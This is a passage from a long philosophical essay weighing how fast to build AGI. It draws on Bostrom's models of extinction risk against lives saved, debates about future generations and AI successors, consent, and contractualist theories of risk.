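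Economic growth could do as much as the cures, but it would take longer. Income in sub-Saharan Africa would have to grow by 10% a year for 38 years, or by 20% a year for 20 years, to reach the present American level. Few countries have ever sustained even 10% growth for long. Amodei is hopeful, "though not confident", that AI could bring unprecedented growth to poor countries. He thinks corruption and weak institutions will be harder to deal with than biology, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if the benefits stayed in rich countries.

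He is more optimistic that medicines would spread, because people generally use drugs once somebody has developed them, and because mobile phones went from a luxury to something most people own. Phones spread because companies could make money selling cheap ones. A treatment for ageing might spread the same way if it were a pill that cost little to make, but perhaps not if it required a month in a good hospital.

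Amodei also notes that many existing treatments have never reached everyone who needs them. Doctors can cure malaria, but children still die of it. A boy with malaria in Niger needs a clinic with the right drugs, and neither launching AGI nor delaying it would help him much this year.

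## Whether humanity's future counts beyond the people now alive

Some philosophers think that the lives of people who may never exist, such as those who might be born in 2200, should largely settle how fast to build AGI, even though people alive now have urgent needs such as malaria treatment. Bostrom has worked out what follows if we count these possible people and if we don't. His 2026 models count only people who already exist, and in them, launching superintelligence within a few years is usually best. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

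### Why delay costs so little on the impersonal view

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. Bostrom estimates that if each star could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion possible lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

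Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because extinction would lose far more than delay. Suppose humanity's future could last a billion years. A year's delay loses a billionth of it. An extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average, which is as much as ten million years of delay. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for what extinction would lose, as the reference page *astronomical waste* points out, but Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

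He says his conclusion doesn't require strict utilitarianism. It also holds for someone who values friendship, character or beauty, provided that more good lives make the world better. He thinks it could also hold with some discounting of the future, but it wouldn't hold with much. If every future year were equally good but counted 3% less than the year before, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about four months. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting.

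The table shows how much the choice of view matters for AGI if a launch today would carry a 20% risk and safety work lowers that risk by a tenth each year. The figures in the last three rows follow from the assumptions that humanity's future would last a billion years and that, as in Binder's model, a successful AGI would remove humanity's other dangers. They are not Bostrom's own figures.

| Who counts | Yearly extinction risk from other dangers | Best wait | Risk at launch |
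|---|---|---|---|
| Present people, Bostrom's basic model | none | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Present people, realistic death rates | none | about 10 years | about 7% |
| Everyone who might live | none | about 160 years | one in 100 million |
| Everyone who might live | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Everyone who might live | 1% | 8 years | 8.7% |

On the impersonal view, it is therefore usually better to wait much longer for AGI, but not always. If humanity had a 1% chance every year of destroying itself by some means other than AGI, which is a very gloomy assumption, people who cared only about humanity's survival would want AGI fairly soon.

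One reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper calls the impersonal view ghastly because it turns everyone now alive into "a rounding error". On this view, the woman with cancer counts as much as someone born in 2500, but the people who might be born after 2500 could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Still, the deaths of millions of patients hardly ever affect the view's conclusions about what to do, and that is a serious objection to it.

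### Why the person-affecting view favours speed

On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people it kills. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this would be a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one very important aim among several.

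For someone who thinks only the people now alive count, the prospect of much longer lives makes speed about as important as safety. Bostrom argued that nobody should be sure enough about future technology to put the chance that people now alive will get such lives below 1%. Extinction would destroy that chance, but so would dying of old age before the technology arrived, so a person with this view must balance the two dangers. Without the prospect of life extension, she would have much less reason to hurry.

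The person-affecting view leaves out future people, even though people will be born whatever we do. Bostrom explains that large decisions change which people are born, for example because different sperm fertilise different eggs. A world that builds AGI in 2030 and a world that waits until 2060 would soon contain different children. None of them would be better off in the other world, since they wouldn't exist there. By the same reasoning, a government that buried leaking nuclear waste would not wrong the people it poisoned three centuries later, if its decision had also changed who was born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and many regard it as a reason to reject the person-affecting view.

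### Whether AI could take humanity's place

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and is sceptical of pausing it, thinks the usual case for delay misuses *Astronomical Waste*. The argument is that extinction would destroy nearly all future value and slowing AI makes extinction less likely, so delay is justified even if it greatly harms present people. This reasoning works for an asteroid, which might leave no civilisation behind. But a superintelligence that killed everyone would survive, and it might fill the galaxy with AIs whose lives were as good as ours. An impartial utilitarian has no reason to care whether those who enjoy the future are human. Barnett concludes that people who treat the two disasters alike are assuming that the human species matters for its own sake.

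Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk gives this some support. It covers any risk that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically limit its potential, and AIs that people built would be intelligent life from Earth.

Barnett calls human extinction a terrible outcome for the people it kills. But every generation dies and gives way to another with somewhat different values, and he isn't convinced that giving way to AIs would be much worse. If extinction is terrible mainly because of the people who die in it, then the concern is for people now alive, and delaying AGI harms them too. He accepts that a utilitarian could favour delay if AIs would have no conscious experiences, or if badly designed ones would cause immense suffering, but he objects that advocates of delay seldom argue for either claim.

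Some readers answered that Barnett had misplaced the burden of proof, because nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would be worth anything. He replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation might also be worth more than ours.

That reply helps Barnett less than it seems to, because delay loses so little value on the impersonal view. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20%, and an AI civilisation would on average be worth 1% less than a human one. The expected loss is then 0.2% of the future's value, as much as would be lost by delaying two million years. Even if the two were worth the same on average, an impartial utilitarian would want to find out which was better before making an irreversible choice. Humans could decide later to create AIs with good lives, but AIs that had wiped us out would probably not bring us back. So Barnett may be right that many advocates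 of delay have a special concern for humanity, but impartial utilitarianism doesn't support haste either.

Other readers defended the special concern. One argued that we share genes and culture with the next generation, so our grandchildren will care about much of what we care about, while an AI might care about almost none of it. Barnett expects AIs to inherit something from us too, because people will choose their training data and methods. Another reader said that he valued human civilisation more than an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. That preference seems reasonable, and Cohen's defence of existing things would support it.

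### A 1% risk against an 8.3% risk

Barnett also compares the risks counting only people now alive. He supposes that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 63 million people die each year, and he expects the number to reach about 74 million in 2035, so roughly 680 million people, or 8.3% of everyone alive, would die during the pause. If AI would have saved them, the pause lowers the average person's risk of dying because of AI by 1 percentage point but raises their risk of dying from something else, mostly the diseases of old age, by 8.3 points. On the same assumption, even a two-year pause that halved the extinction risk would add more risk than it removed.

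The calculation assumes that AI would prevent every death from the day the pause would have begun. If AI prevented only half of them, the 8.3% would fall to about 4%. The result depends even more on the starting risk. If that risk is only 2%, a pause longer than about two years and five months loses more people than it saves, even if it removes the danger completely. At a starting risk of 25%, halving the risk would save 12.5% of humanity on average, so the ten-year pause would be worthwhile.

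The reader Barnett was answering said he had once used such low figures only because they were easy to defend. He expected each year of a pause to lower the risk by notably more than one percentage point. But he agreed that pausing would be a mistake if it achieved less than that and future lives counted for nothing. He also said he was in his mid-twenties and could probably wait. Barnett replied that an American man of 25 has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, which is close to Barnett's own estimate of the chance that AI will kill him in the next twenty years. He then asked whether the reader had any elderly relatives he cared about.

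Counting a few centuries of future births can reverse Barnett's result, even if humanity never spreads through the galaxy. If about 68 billion lives depend on humanity's survival, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point saves as many lives on average as the pause loses. Eight billion of those people are already alive, and at today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, the other 60 billion would be born within about 460 years. If a future person counted only a tenth as much as a present one, humanity would need to last about 4,600 years instead.

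### Whether present people care about posterity

Later generations may also matter because people now alive care about them. If a grandmother wants her village to still exist in 200 years, a disastrous AGI launch would kill her and also prevent what she wanted for the village.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom's 2026 models count only people's own good years of life, although ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another critic likens this approach to advising a man who doesn't mind killing others as long as he survives. The critic adds that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a very small chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here.

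Bostrom answers that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much to living people in other countries. Governments spend far less on storing nuclear waste safely and preventing climate change than on benefits for present citizens, and they leave large debts to later generations. The critic agrees that governments don't value future people equally, but he thinks this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive dies happy. He predicts that almost any politician would call it catastrophic if everyone became infertile, even if everybody already born lived out a happy life. He thinks governments neglect the distant future mostly because they can't predict it, a reason that doesn't apply to extinction because its consequences are easy to predict.

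A reader on Bostrom's side asks how anyone could test the claim that people care strongly about humanity's long-term future. The reader points to falling birth rates across the world, people saving too little even for themselves, and demand for cheap fuel that keeps outweighing concern about the climate. Barnett agrees, and says the way people spend their time and money shows that they care mostly about themselves and their families.

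This is good evidence that most people aren't longtermists, but weak evidence about whether they would mind extinction. A couple who stop at one child may still be appalled by the thought of a last generation. People also rarely spend money to protect things they assume are safe, and most of us take it for granted that there will be people in 2200.

Barnett also proposes a thought experiment comparing two worlds. In the first, everyone lives for another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would prefer the first world, and he is probably right. But that shows only that there are some harms people wouldn't accept for the survival of the species. The choice would be much harder if people in the second world lived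 ordinary lives and had descendants.

### Scheffler and the experiments on extinction

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler comes close to posing that harder choice. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks us to imagine living a full life while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. The asteroid would cut many other people's lives short, so he also considers a world like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where nobody can have children any more but nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks many of our activities would seem pointless even then. A cancer researcher whose work needs fifty years would have little reason to continue, and novelists and teachers might lose heart too. Because we manage to live with the knowledge that we will die, Scheffler concludes that in some respects the existence of people we will never meet matters more to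 us than our own survival.

If he is right, counting years of life misses something that present people need. But he is predicting how people would react, and some might go on enjoying music and one another's company. His argument also supports concern for the next few generations more clearly than concern for trillions of people around distant stars. Radical life extension would weaken it, because a researcher who expected to live for 1,400 years could finish her work and use the results herself.

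His argument is also relevant to Barnett's. Someone who had spent her life keeping a village dialect alive would find little comfort in a galaxy full of AIs, even if a mathematician might be content for AIs to continue her work.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports experiments on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, including a group of British students. The experiments draw on a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. Participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction, but they didn't generally find extinction uniquely bad compared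 with a catastrophe that left enough survivors to recover.

More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked about an animal species instead of humans, or about a disaster that did less direct harm to people already alive, such as one that made them infertile. Asking participants to consider the long-term consequences had a similar effect, as did telling them that extinction would prevent a utopian future. When people first hear of a catastrophe, they seem to think mainly of its victims, broadly in line with the person-affecting view, and many then give more weight to the future once somebody mentions it.

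Bostrom's defender cites this study as evidence that people aren't longtermists. That fairly describes their first answers, but people who think extinction needs preventing aren't indifferent to it. How much they would give up to prevent it is a separate question. Someone could think extinction is the worst thing that could happen and still want the government to spend more on hospitals, because they consider extinction very unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) treats the three judgements in its title as separate.

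### Giving up a tenth of a very long life

Even a modest concern for future generations would considerably change the results of Bostrom's basic model. One reader of his paper reprogrammed the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. He calculated the best launch date for someone who cares only about herself, then postponed the launch until her life expectancy had fallen by 10%.

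When the starting risk of catastrophe is 20%, the wait before launch grows from eight months to eleven years. The risk at launch falls from almost 19% to about 6%, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every launch in Bostrom's basic table comes at least four years later, many come ten to twenty years later, and launching at once is never the best choice in the model. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every launch would come at least 28 years later, and those who faced a starting risk of 20% or less could still expect more than 550 years of life.

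The reader calls his method crude and notes that the sacrifice achieves nothing if safety doesn't improve during the wait. Nobody knows whether people would accept even the 10% sacrifice. Giving up 112 years is less of a loss than it sounds, because they would come out of centuries that nobody has yet.

The sacrifice would also be shared unequally, which the average doesn't show. In the 20% case, more than a fifth of the people now alive would die during the extra ten years, because the model uses such a high death rate. At realistic death rates, the share would be nearer a tenth. Those who died would lose all of the longer life, while everyone who survived to a successful launch would lose none of it. The woman with cancer would almost certainly be one of those who died, whether or not she cared about future generations.

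## Whether to follow people's wishes or their interests

A woman who would give up years of her own life for later generations wants something that isn't in her interest, at least if her interest is to live long and well. People's wishes and interests may also conflict over AGI. If most people reject AGI but it would lengthen and improve their lives, whoever decides whether to build it must choose between what people want and what is good for them.

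Two readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper raised this problem. One of them, Kulveit, objected that its comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's own preferences, as if a utilitarian planner should decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help her make it. He thinks we can work out how each choice about AI would affect people's interests without first settling who ought to choose. He also expects a less than ideal process to decide AI's future, so he thinks the main question may be how various groups would want to nudge that process.

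This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But advice helps a patient choose only if it covers what she cares about. A pianist couldn't make an informed choice about surgery if her surgeon told her the chances of survival but not that she would lose the fine control of her fingers. Likewise, someone who mainly wants to live in a world she understands learns little from Bostrom's figures.

The other reader pointed out that many people don't share the transhumanist wish to use technology to take human beings far beyond their present limits. Both religious people and educated secular people cite Prometheus, Frankenstein and Gilgamesh as warnings against overreaching. They want humanity to survive but may find superintelligence and endless youth repellent, possibly almost as repellent as the end of humanity. The reader asked whether an analysis like Bostrom's should start from a committed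 transhumanist's preferences or also take these people's preferences into account.

The results of Bostrom's models can depend on whose preferences go into them. The models include some preferences, since the discount rate and the diminishing value of extra years describe how people feel about their own futures. But his main models assume that life after AGI is either as good as life now or twice as good, and a conservative might choose a much lower figure. If she thought it would be half as good, then under his simplest formula she should still accept a launch at any risk below 94%, because she would live 35 times as long. She should refuse a perfectly safe launch only if she thought life afterwards would be less than a thirty-fifth as good. If she discounted the future by 3% a year, she should refuse a safe launch unless life afterwards was more than about 56% as good as life now. If instead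 she saw no value in years after 90, it would have to be more than 70% as good.

### The same vote under three standards

Suppose AGI is ready and an official must decide whether to release it. She knows, as nobody could today, that it is safe and would give the average person fifty more healthy years. In a referendum, 60% vote against releasing it.

If the official follows stated preferences, she keeps AGI switched off. Anyone can check a count of votes, so she can't pass off her own wishes as the public's. But a person's stated preferences can conflict. A man may say that he doesn't want AGI but does want a cure for his wife's Parkinson's disease. If only AGI could provide the cure, the official can't give him both. A vote also gives one person's mild dislike of AGI as much weight as a dying woman's hope that it could save her.

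If the official follows informed preferences, she needs to know why people voted as they did.

| Why a voter said no | Stated preferences | Informed preferences | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects the extra years to be frail ones | Keep AGI off | Release it, if she would want healthy years | Release it |
| She expects AGI to kill everyone | Keep AGI off | Probably release it, since in this example it is safe | Release it |
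| She values being a translator whom readers need | Keep AGI off | Keep it off, if she would still value this after thinking it through | Depends on how much being needed adds to a good life |
| She thinks nobody should live to 300 | Keep AGI off | Depends on whether her reasons survive argument | Release it |

The official would have to correct mistakes on both sides. Suppose 60% of people oppose AGI, and a quarter of them would change their minds if they knew the facts. Opposition would then fall to 45%, and the majority would favour AGI. But if a quarter of the original supporters were also mistaken, perhaps because they expected to keep their jobs, correcting them too would bring opposition back to 55%. People who appeal to what the public would want on reflection tend to look for mistakes only among those who disagree with them.

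If the official does what is best for people regardless of what they want, she will probably release AGI, but she still needs a view of what makes a life go well. A long and pleasant life may not be enough if living well also includes being useful to others or getting what one wants. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that most of Bostrom's analysis considers only "hedonic well-being", meaning how pleasant people's lives are. This is slightly unfair, because the quality weights could include anything that makes a year good. They could not, however, include the grandmother's wish for her village to outlast her.

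### The fox and the grapes

A voter can learn the facts about AGI and still not know how she would feel after living with it for fifty years. An official might predict that most people would approve by then, but their approval wouldn't show that the choice had been a good one, because people often come to like what they have and stop wanting what they can't get.

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (2016), in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, calls such a preference adaptive because it has adjusted to what seems possible. He criticizes the utilitarian idea that a society should aim to give people what they want. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he rejects them only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from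 him. Elster also argues that if people's wishes adapted without limit, the aim of satisfying them would give no guidance, because people would be satisfied with whatever we did.

People may accept death because they can't avoid it, which would make their acceptance an adaptive preference. Everyone who has praised a timely death did so without the option of not ageing. Even Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king in the reader's list of warnings, searched for eternal life after his friend died, and stopped only because he failed to get it.

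But people accept death in different ways. A man may persuade himself that all very old people are miserable because he can't avoid growing old. Like the fox, he has a false belief, and he might want to live to 120 if he met people of that age who were enjoying themselves. In the surveys, people chose longer lives once they could expect good health, which suggests that many are like him. A woman may instead agree that more healthy years would be good but train herself, as the Stoics advised, not to crave them, and she has made no mistake. Elster quotes S.-C. Kolm's remark that the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

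Showing that a preference began with a lack of choice isn't enough to discount it. A man who was too poor to leave his village might come to love it, then inherit a fortune and still prefer to stay, even knowing how his love of the village began. He is no longer like the fox who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them. Some people would probably accept death in the same way even if they could stop ageing, but we can't find out how many until a treatment is available.

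Few people ask to live to 150, but this is weak evidence that such a life would do them no good, because they may dismiss it only because they can't have it. It would be wrong to withhold a longer life from people because they dismiss it, and also wrong to force it on them, so we should offer it. A doctor could do this with a pill against ageing, but nobody can merely offer AGI, because it would also change the world for people who declined it.

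People's preferences can also adapt in favour of AGI. Someone who believes that nothing can stop it has a motive to look for its good points, and many Americans expect it to arrive. The fable also doesn't fit the translator, because she wants to keep something she already has and isn't belittling something she can't reach. She may still be biased towards the status quo.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

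Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an extreme form of the appeal to informed preferences. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for very advanced AI. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it, the AI would do what people now alive would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it did and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had more self-control. It would follow these improved wishes only to the extent that most people's improved wishes agreed.

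LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the basic idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A. You know the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A wouldn't help him. Instead, you work out what he would choose if he knew what you know, and conclude that he really wants box B.

CEV might overrule the 60% who voted against AGI, but it might also give them much of what they want. Fully informed people could agree that ageing should end and that AI should otherwise leave daily life alone. Another advantage of CEV is that it doesn't favour the values of whoever builds the system. One of Bostrom's readers asked whether CEV amounts to the person-affecting view put into practice. It is based only on the wishes of people who already exist, but it would count whatever they cared about, including the survival of humanity.

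We can't use CEV to decide whether to build AGI, because only a very advanced AI could work out what it implies. According to Arbital, CEV is meant only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align such an AI with complicated goals. It is also unclear whether the improved versions of people that CEV relies on would still represent the original people. A translator who could think as fast as a superintelligence might find Hungarian verse very simple and see no reason to save her profession. Today's translator could fairly reply that this is a stranger's opinion, as Williams might put it.

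Someone could also simply tell Fred where the diamond is. He would then choose box B himself, and nobody would need to extrapolate his wishes. If he heard the facts and still insisted on box A, it would be much harder to maintain that he really wanted box B. With AGI, nobody has seen how either building it or not building it would turn out.

### The patient who says no

Doctors are expected to deal with patients in much the same way. A doctor should explain the treatment and correct any misunderstandings. If a competent adult still refuses it, the doctor must normally respect her decision, even if she will die as a result. Many Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds. A patient is competent if she can understand and weigh the choice, even if she chooses badly.

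So doctors must inform patients, but they then follow what the patient says, not what she would say if she were wiser. One reason is that others often misjudge what a patient wants, as the relatives of the hospital patients over eighty did. But even a surgeon who was certain to be correct would have no right to operate on a competent woman who refused. It is her body and her life, and a good result wouldn't make up for taking the decision away from her.

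Another reason for caution is that people who claim to know others' true interests often have interests of their own. Husbands once controlled their wives' property and empires ruled other peoples, supposedly for their own good. The leaders of AI companies stand to gain money, power and fame from AGI. Häggström suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, and thinks "glory and ambition" probably drive him more than money does. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with Amodei's later call for a slower pace. Opponents of AGI can have interests too. A lawyer who earns a lot because lawyers are scarce may sincerely believe that clients need a human lawyer. Having such an interest doesn't prove someone wrong, but it is a good reason not to let them decide what everybody else would want on reflection.

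Häggström imagines an advocate of building AGI quickly who says that people are confused about their preferences, and that their true ones match Bostrom's analysis. He calls this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects giving people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. (In Bostrom's model, launching at that risk makes sense only if waiting would do very little to make AGI safer.) Häggström expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd. Bostrom comes closest to the imagined advocate when he argues that people who find seventy years enough are confusing age with its illnesses. But he is trying to persuade them, which respects them more than overruling them would.

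### A refusal that binds everyone

A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion doesn't stop the patient in the next bed from having one. A ban on AGI is more like a vote by the patients on a ward to close the operating theatre. The 60% would be refusing on behalf of the other 40%, who may include the woman with cancer. Her right to refuse treatment doesn't entitle anyone else to refuse it for her.

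The same reasoning counts against a launch, since releasing AGI would be like operating on a whole ward because some of the patients had asked for it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) discusses why medical consent is hard to extend to projects that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would stop all such projects, much as in the red button thought experiment. But he cites Hansson's view that anything less isn't informed consent, because it leaves people "without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore asks for collective democratic consent instead, and in *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree. That may be the most anyone can reasonably ask, but the people who were outvoted still wouldn't have consented.

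The patients here are eight billion people who disagree, so no single patient's preferences could settle the matter. This complicates both Kulveit's objection and Bostrom's reply that the patient presumably decides.

Part of the conflict would disappear if the official separated people's wishes about their own lives from their wishes about other people's. A man who doesn't want to live to 150 can decline life-extending treatment, and nobody should pressure him to accept it. If he voted against AGI because he doesn't want his neighbour to live to 150 either, that wish should count for much less than the neighbour's wish to live.

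But many objections concern the world that people share. The translator wants readers who need her, and declining to use AGI herself won't keep them if they use it for translations. People could form communities that do without AGI, as the Amish do without owning cars. This would preserve some ways of life, but the communities would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AGI outside and would have no protection if it went wrong.

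In the official's case, AGI is certain to be safe. She could explain this, hold a second vote, and promise an income and a choice of how to live to those who would lose their work. If most people still said no, she would have to weigh the translator's loss, which she could make up for only in part, against the deaths of people whom AGI would have saved. Those deaths are a strong argument for releasing AGI even against the majority's wishes, but the argument depends on her being certain that it is safe. If AGI might kill everyone, the people who voted against it would be protecting their lives as well as their way of life.

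## Who may impose the risk, or withhold the benefit, for everyone

Nobody who launches AGI will be certain that it is safe, so a launch would endanger people who had refused the risk. A ban would deny a possible cure to people who were willing to take it. The woman with cancer can volunteer for a trial of an untested drug without endangering her neighbours, but launching AGI for her benefit would expose them to the risk too. Even if everyone who wanted AGI moved to a remote island to build it, a system that escaped their control could still threaten a shepherd in Mongolia. A ban would also have to apply to everyone, because it couldn't protect people who refused the risk if others were still free to build AGI.

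People who want no change could avoid some of it by declining treatments for ageing or forming communities that do without AGI, but nobody could opt out of the danger. The hardest case would be the children in such communities, because a girl with leukaemia that doctors outside could cure hasn't chosen to do without AGI. Courts already order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses when the parents refuse.

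### One launch and two people

Suppose that launching AGI has a 30% chance of killing everyone at once and otherwise gives everyone twenty extra years. A woman of 25 with 60 years left would then have a 70% chance of living another 80. Her remaining life expectancy would be 0.7 × 80, or 56 years, so she would lose four years on average. A man in his eighties with six years left would have a 70% chance of living another 26, or about 18 years on average, so he would gain about twelve.

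This launch would benefit only people with fewer than about 47 years left to live. Those who would lose are roughly the people under 30, slightly less than half of humanity. The average person has 40 years left and would gain two years, so Bostrom's simplest formula favours the launch.

In about fourteen years the woman will have fewer than 47 years left, and at the same odds she would then gain from a launch too. She can wait that long, but the man can't. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, mention an extreme case in which people who care very little about their distant future might want to postpone superintelligence until they are close to death, because its arrival could briefly raise the risk of dying.

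### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Professional risk analysts usually accept a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total harms. The launch is acceptable by that standard, because the man's twelve years outweigh the woman's four. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this lets one person's gain justify endangering another. For example, a polluting factory may enrich a whole country while the people living beside it breathe nearly all the smoke.

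Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, and asks when other considerations may override it. One possible answer is that nobody should face a risk unless it brings them a greater benefit. This would protect the woman, but it would also stop all road traffic, since a stranger's driving endangers her without benefiting her. Requiring everyone's actual consent has the same problem, because people would block one another's cars and coal fires until nobody could do anything.

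Hansson avoids this by letting people exchange risks. For example, you may drive past my house if I may drive past yours. The exchange can also be indirect. A man who lives near a factory whose products he never uses may buy things from another factory that endangers somebody else. Hansson would therefore allow a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. He adds that the system must be equitable, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous work to one class of people and leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside it.

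The launch fails this test unless the woman gets something else in return for the four years she loses. A better life afterwards could make up for them if each year were more than about 7% better than a year is now, because her 56 years would then be worth more than the 60 she has. The exchange could still be unfair, since she would risk most of her life for almost no gain while the man would risk six years for a large gain.

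The idea of exchange also fits AGI poorly, because it works best with many small risks. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's road deaths from 400 a year to 300, a government that requires them can be fairly sure of saving about a hundred lives a year, because luck evens out over so many accidents. Hansson argues that luck doesn't even out in a single, unrepeated event, such as a nuclear war. So a person could reasonably refuse an AGI launch even if it raised her life expectancy, because if it failed, no one could make it up to her in a later exchange.

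In reality, nobody would know that the risk was 30%. Hansson imagines that he has checked a revolver and found it empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, but he would still refuse to let somebody point it at his head and pull the trigger. He thinks this is reasonable because we should take smaller doubts seriously when more is at stake. Similarly, someone who hears from an AI company that the risk is 2% has to allow for the chance that the company is wrong. That chance may worry her more than the 2% does, so she can be cautious without having misunderstood the figure.

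### Contractualism before and after the event

Contractualists, who mostly follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right if we can justify it to each person it affects. They compare individual complaints without adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death. They disagree about which complaints to compare when an act is risky. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the "ex ante" view, which bases complaints on each person's prospects before anyone acts. The "ex post" view bases them on the harm people end up suffering.

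Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine will certainly save them all but will paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick would use the riskier vaccine. A loving parent would choose it for a single child, and the same is true for each of the million, so we could tell every child that we did what was best for them. On the ex post view we should use the vaccine that paralyses, because about a thousand children will die if we use the riskier one, and each of them has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

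The two views also lead to opposite conclusions about the launch. Before the outcome is known, launching lowers the woman's life expectancy by four years and a ban lowers the man's by twelve, so he has the stronger complaint and the ex ante view favours launching. But if the launch fails, the woman loses 60 years, whereas the man loses at most 20 under a ban, so the ex post view favours the ban. The table adds a second case, with four people like the woman for every one like the man.

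| Standard | One young person, one old | Four young people, one old |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total life expectancy | Launch | Don't launch |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Don't launch, unless the young person gets enough in return | Don't launch, unless all four do |
| Ex ante contractualism | Launch | Launch |
| Ex post contractualism | Don't launch | Don't launch |

Because the ex ante view doesn't add people's complaints together, it would favour the launch even if there were a billion young people and one old man. Frick recognises this kind of problem in discussing a trapped miner, Jones, who will certainly die unless the mine's owners spend a large sum to rescue him. The same money could instead pay for safety work that cuts the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred other workers. Frick would rescue Jones, although the safety work would be expected to save two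 lives, because none of the hundred has nearly as strong a claim as Jones. But if the safety work covered a thousand workers and would be expected to save twenty lives, he accepts that his theory goes too far and that the greater loss of life should count as well.

The woman with cancer is in much the same position as Jones. Launching AGI for her sake at a 30% risk would mean 2.4 billion expected deaths, so Frick would presumably let the number of deaths count here too. Rüger objects that a theory isn't worth much on its own if it needs other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

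The ex ante view is even harder to accept if successful AGI would let people live 1,400 years. Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would then raise the life expectancy of a newborn who could otherwise expect to live 73 years. If life expectancy is the right measure of a person's prospects, such a launch improves everybody's prospects, and nobody has an ex ante complaint against it. Most people would rather give up the ex ante view, or that measure of prospects, than accept the launch.

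Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view makes too much depend on what we don't know. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him either shoot the hostage in the last box dead or injure the other 25 slightly but permanently. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the last box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who dies. On Rüger's figures, each then has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at the last box, so Frick's view implies that you should let him. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make it right to let somebody die. By the same reasoning, if we knew that AGI would start a war that killed a million people, not knowing which million wouldn't make the launch acceptable.

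The ex post view also has a difficulty, because it could forbid a launch with a one-in-a-million risk. Rüger thinks its supporters should take account of how likely each complaint is to arise. If we multiply the complaints by their probabilities, the woman's is 0.3 × 60, or 18 years, and the man's is 0.7 × 20, or 14. That still counts narrowly against the launch, but at any risk below 25% it would count in favour. The ex post view is also more persuasive about vaccines than about AGI, because some of the vaccinated children will almost certainly die, leaving somebody with a strong complaint, whereas after the launch most likely nobody will have one.

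People often justify risky activities such as driving partly by promising to compensate victims through insurance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why we owe victims compensation. If a launch killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive it, so any payment to the woman would have to come beforehand. The man could receive compensation during a ban, such as better care and more spending on ordinary medical research, but that might not save him.

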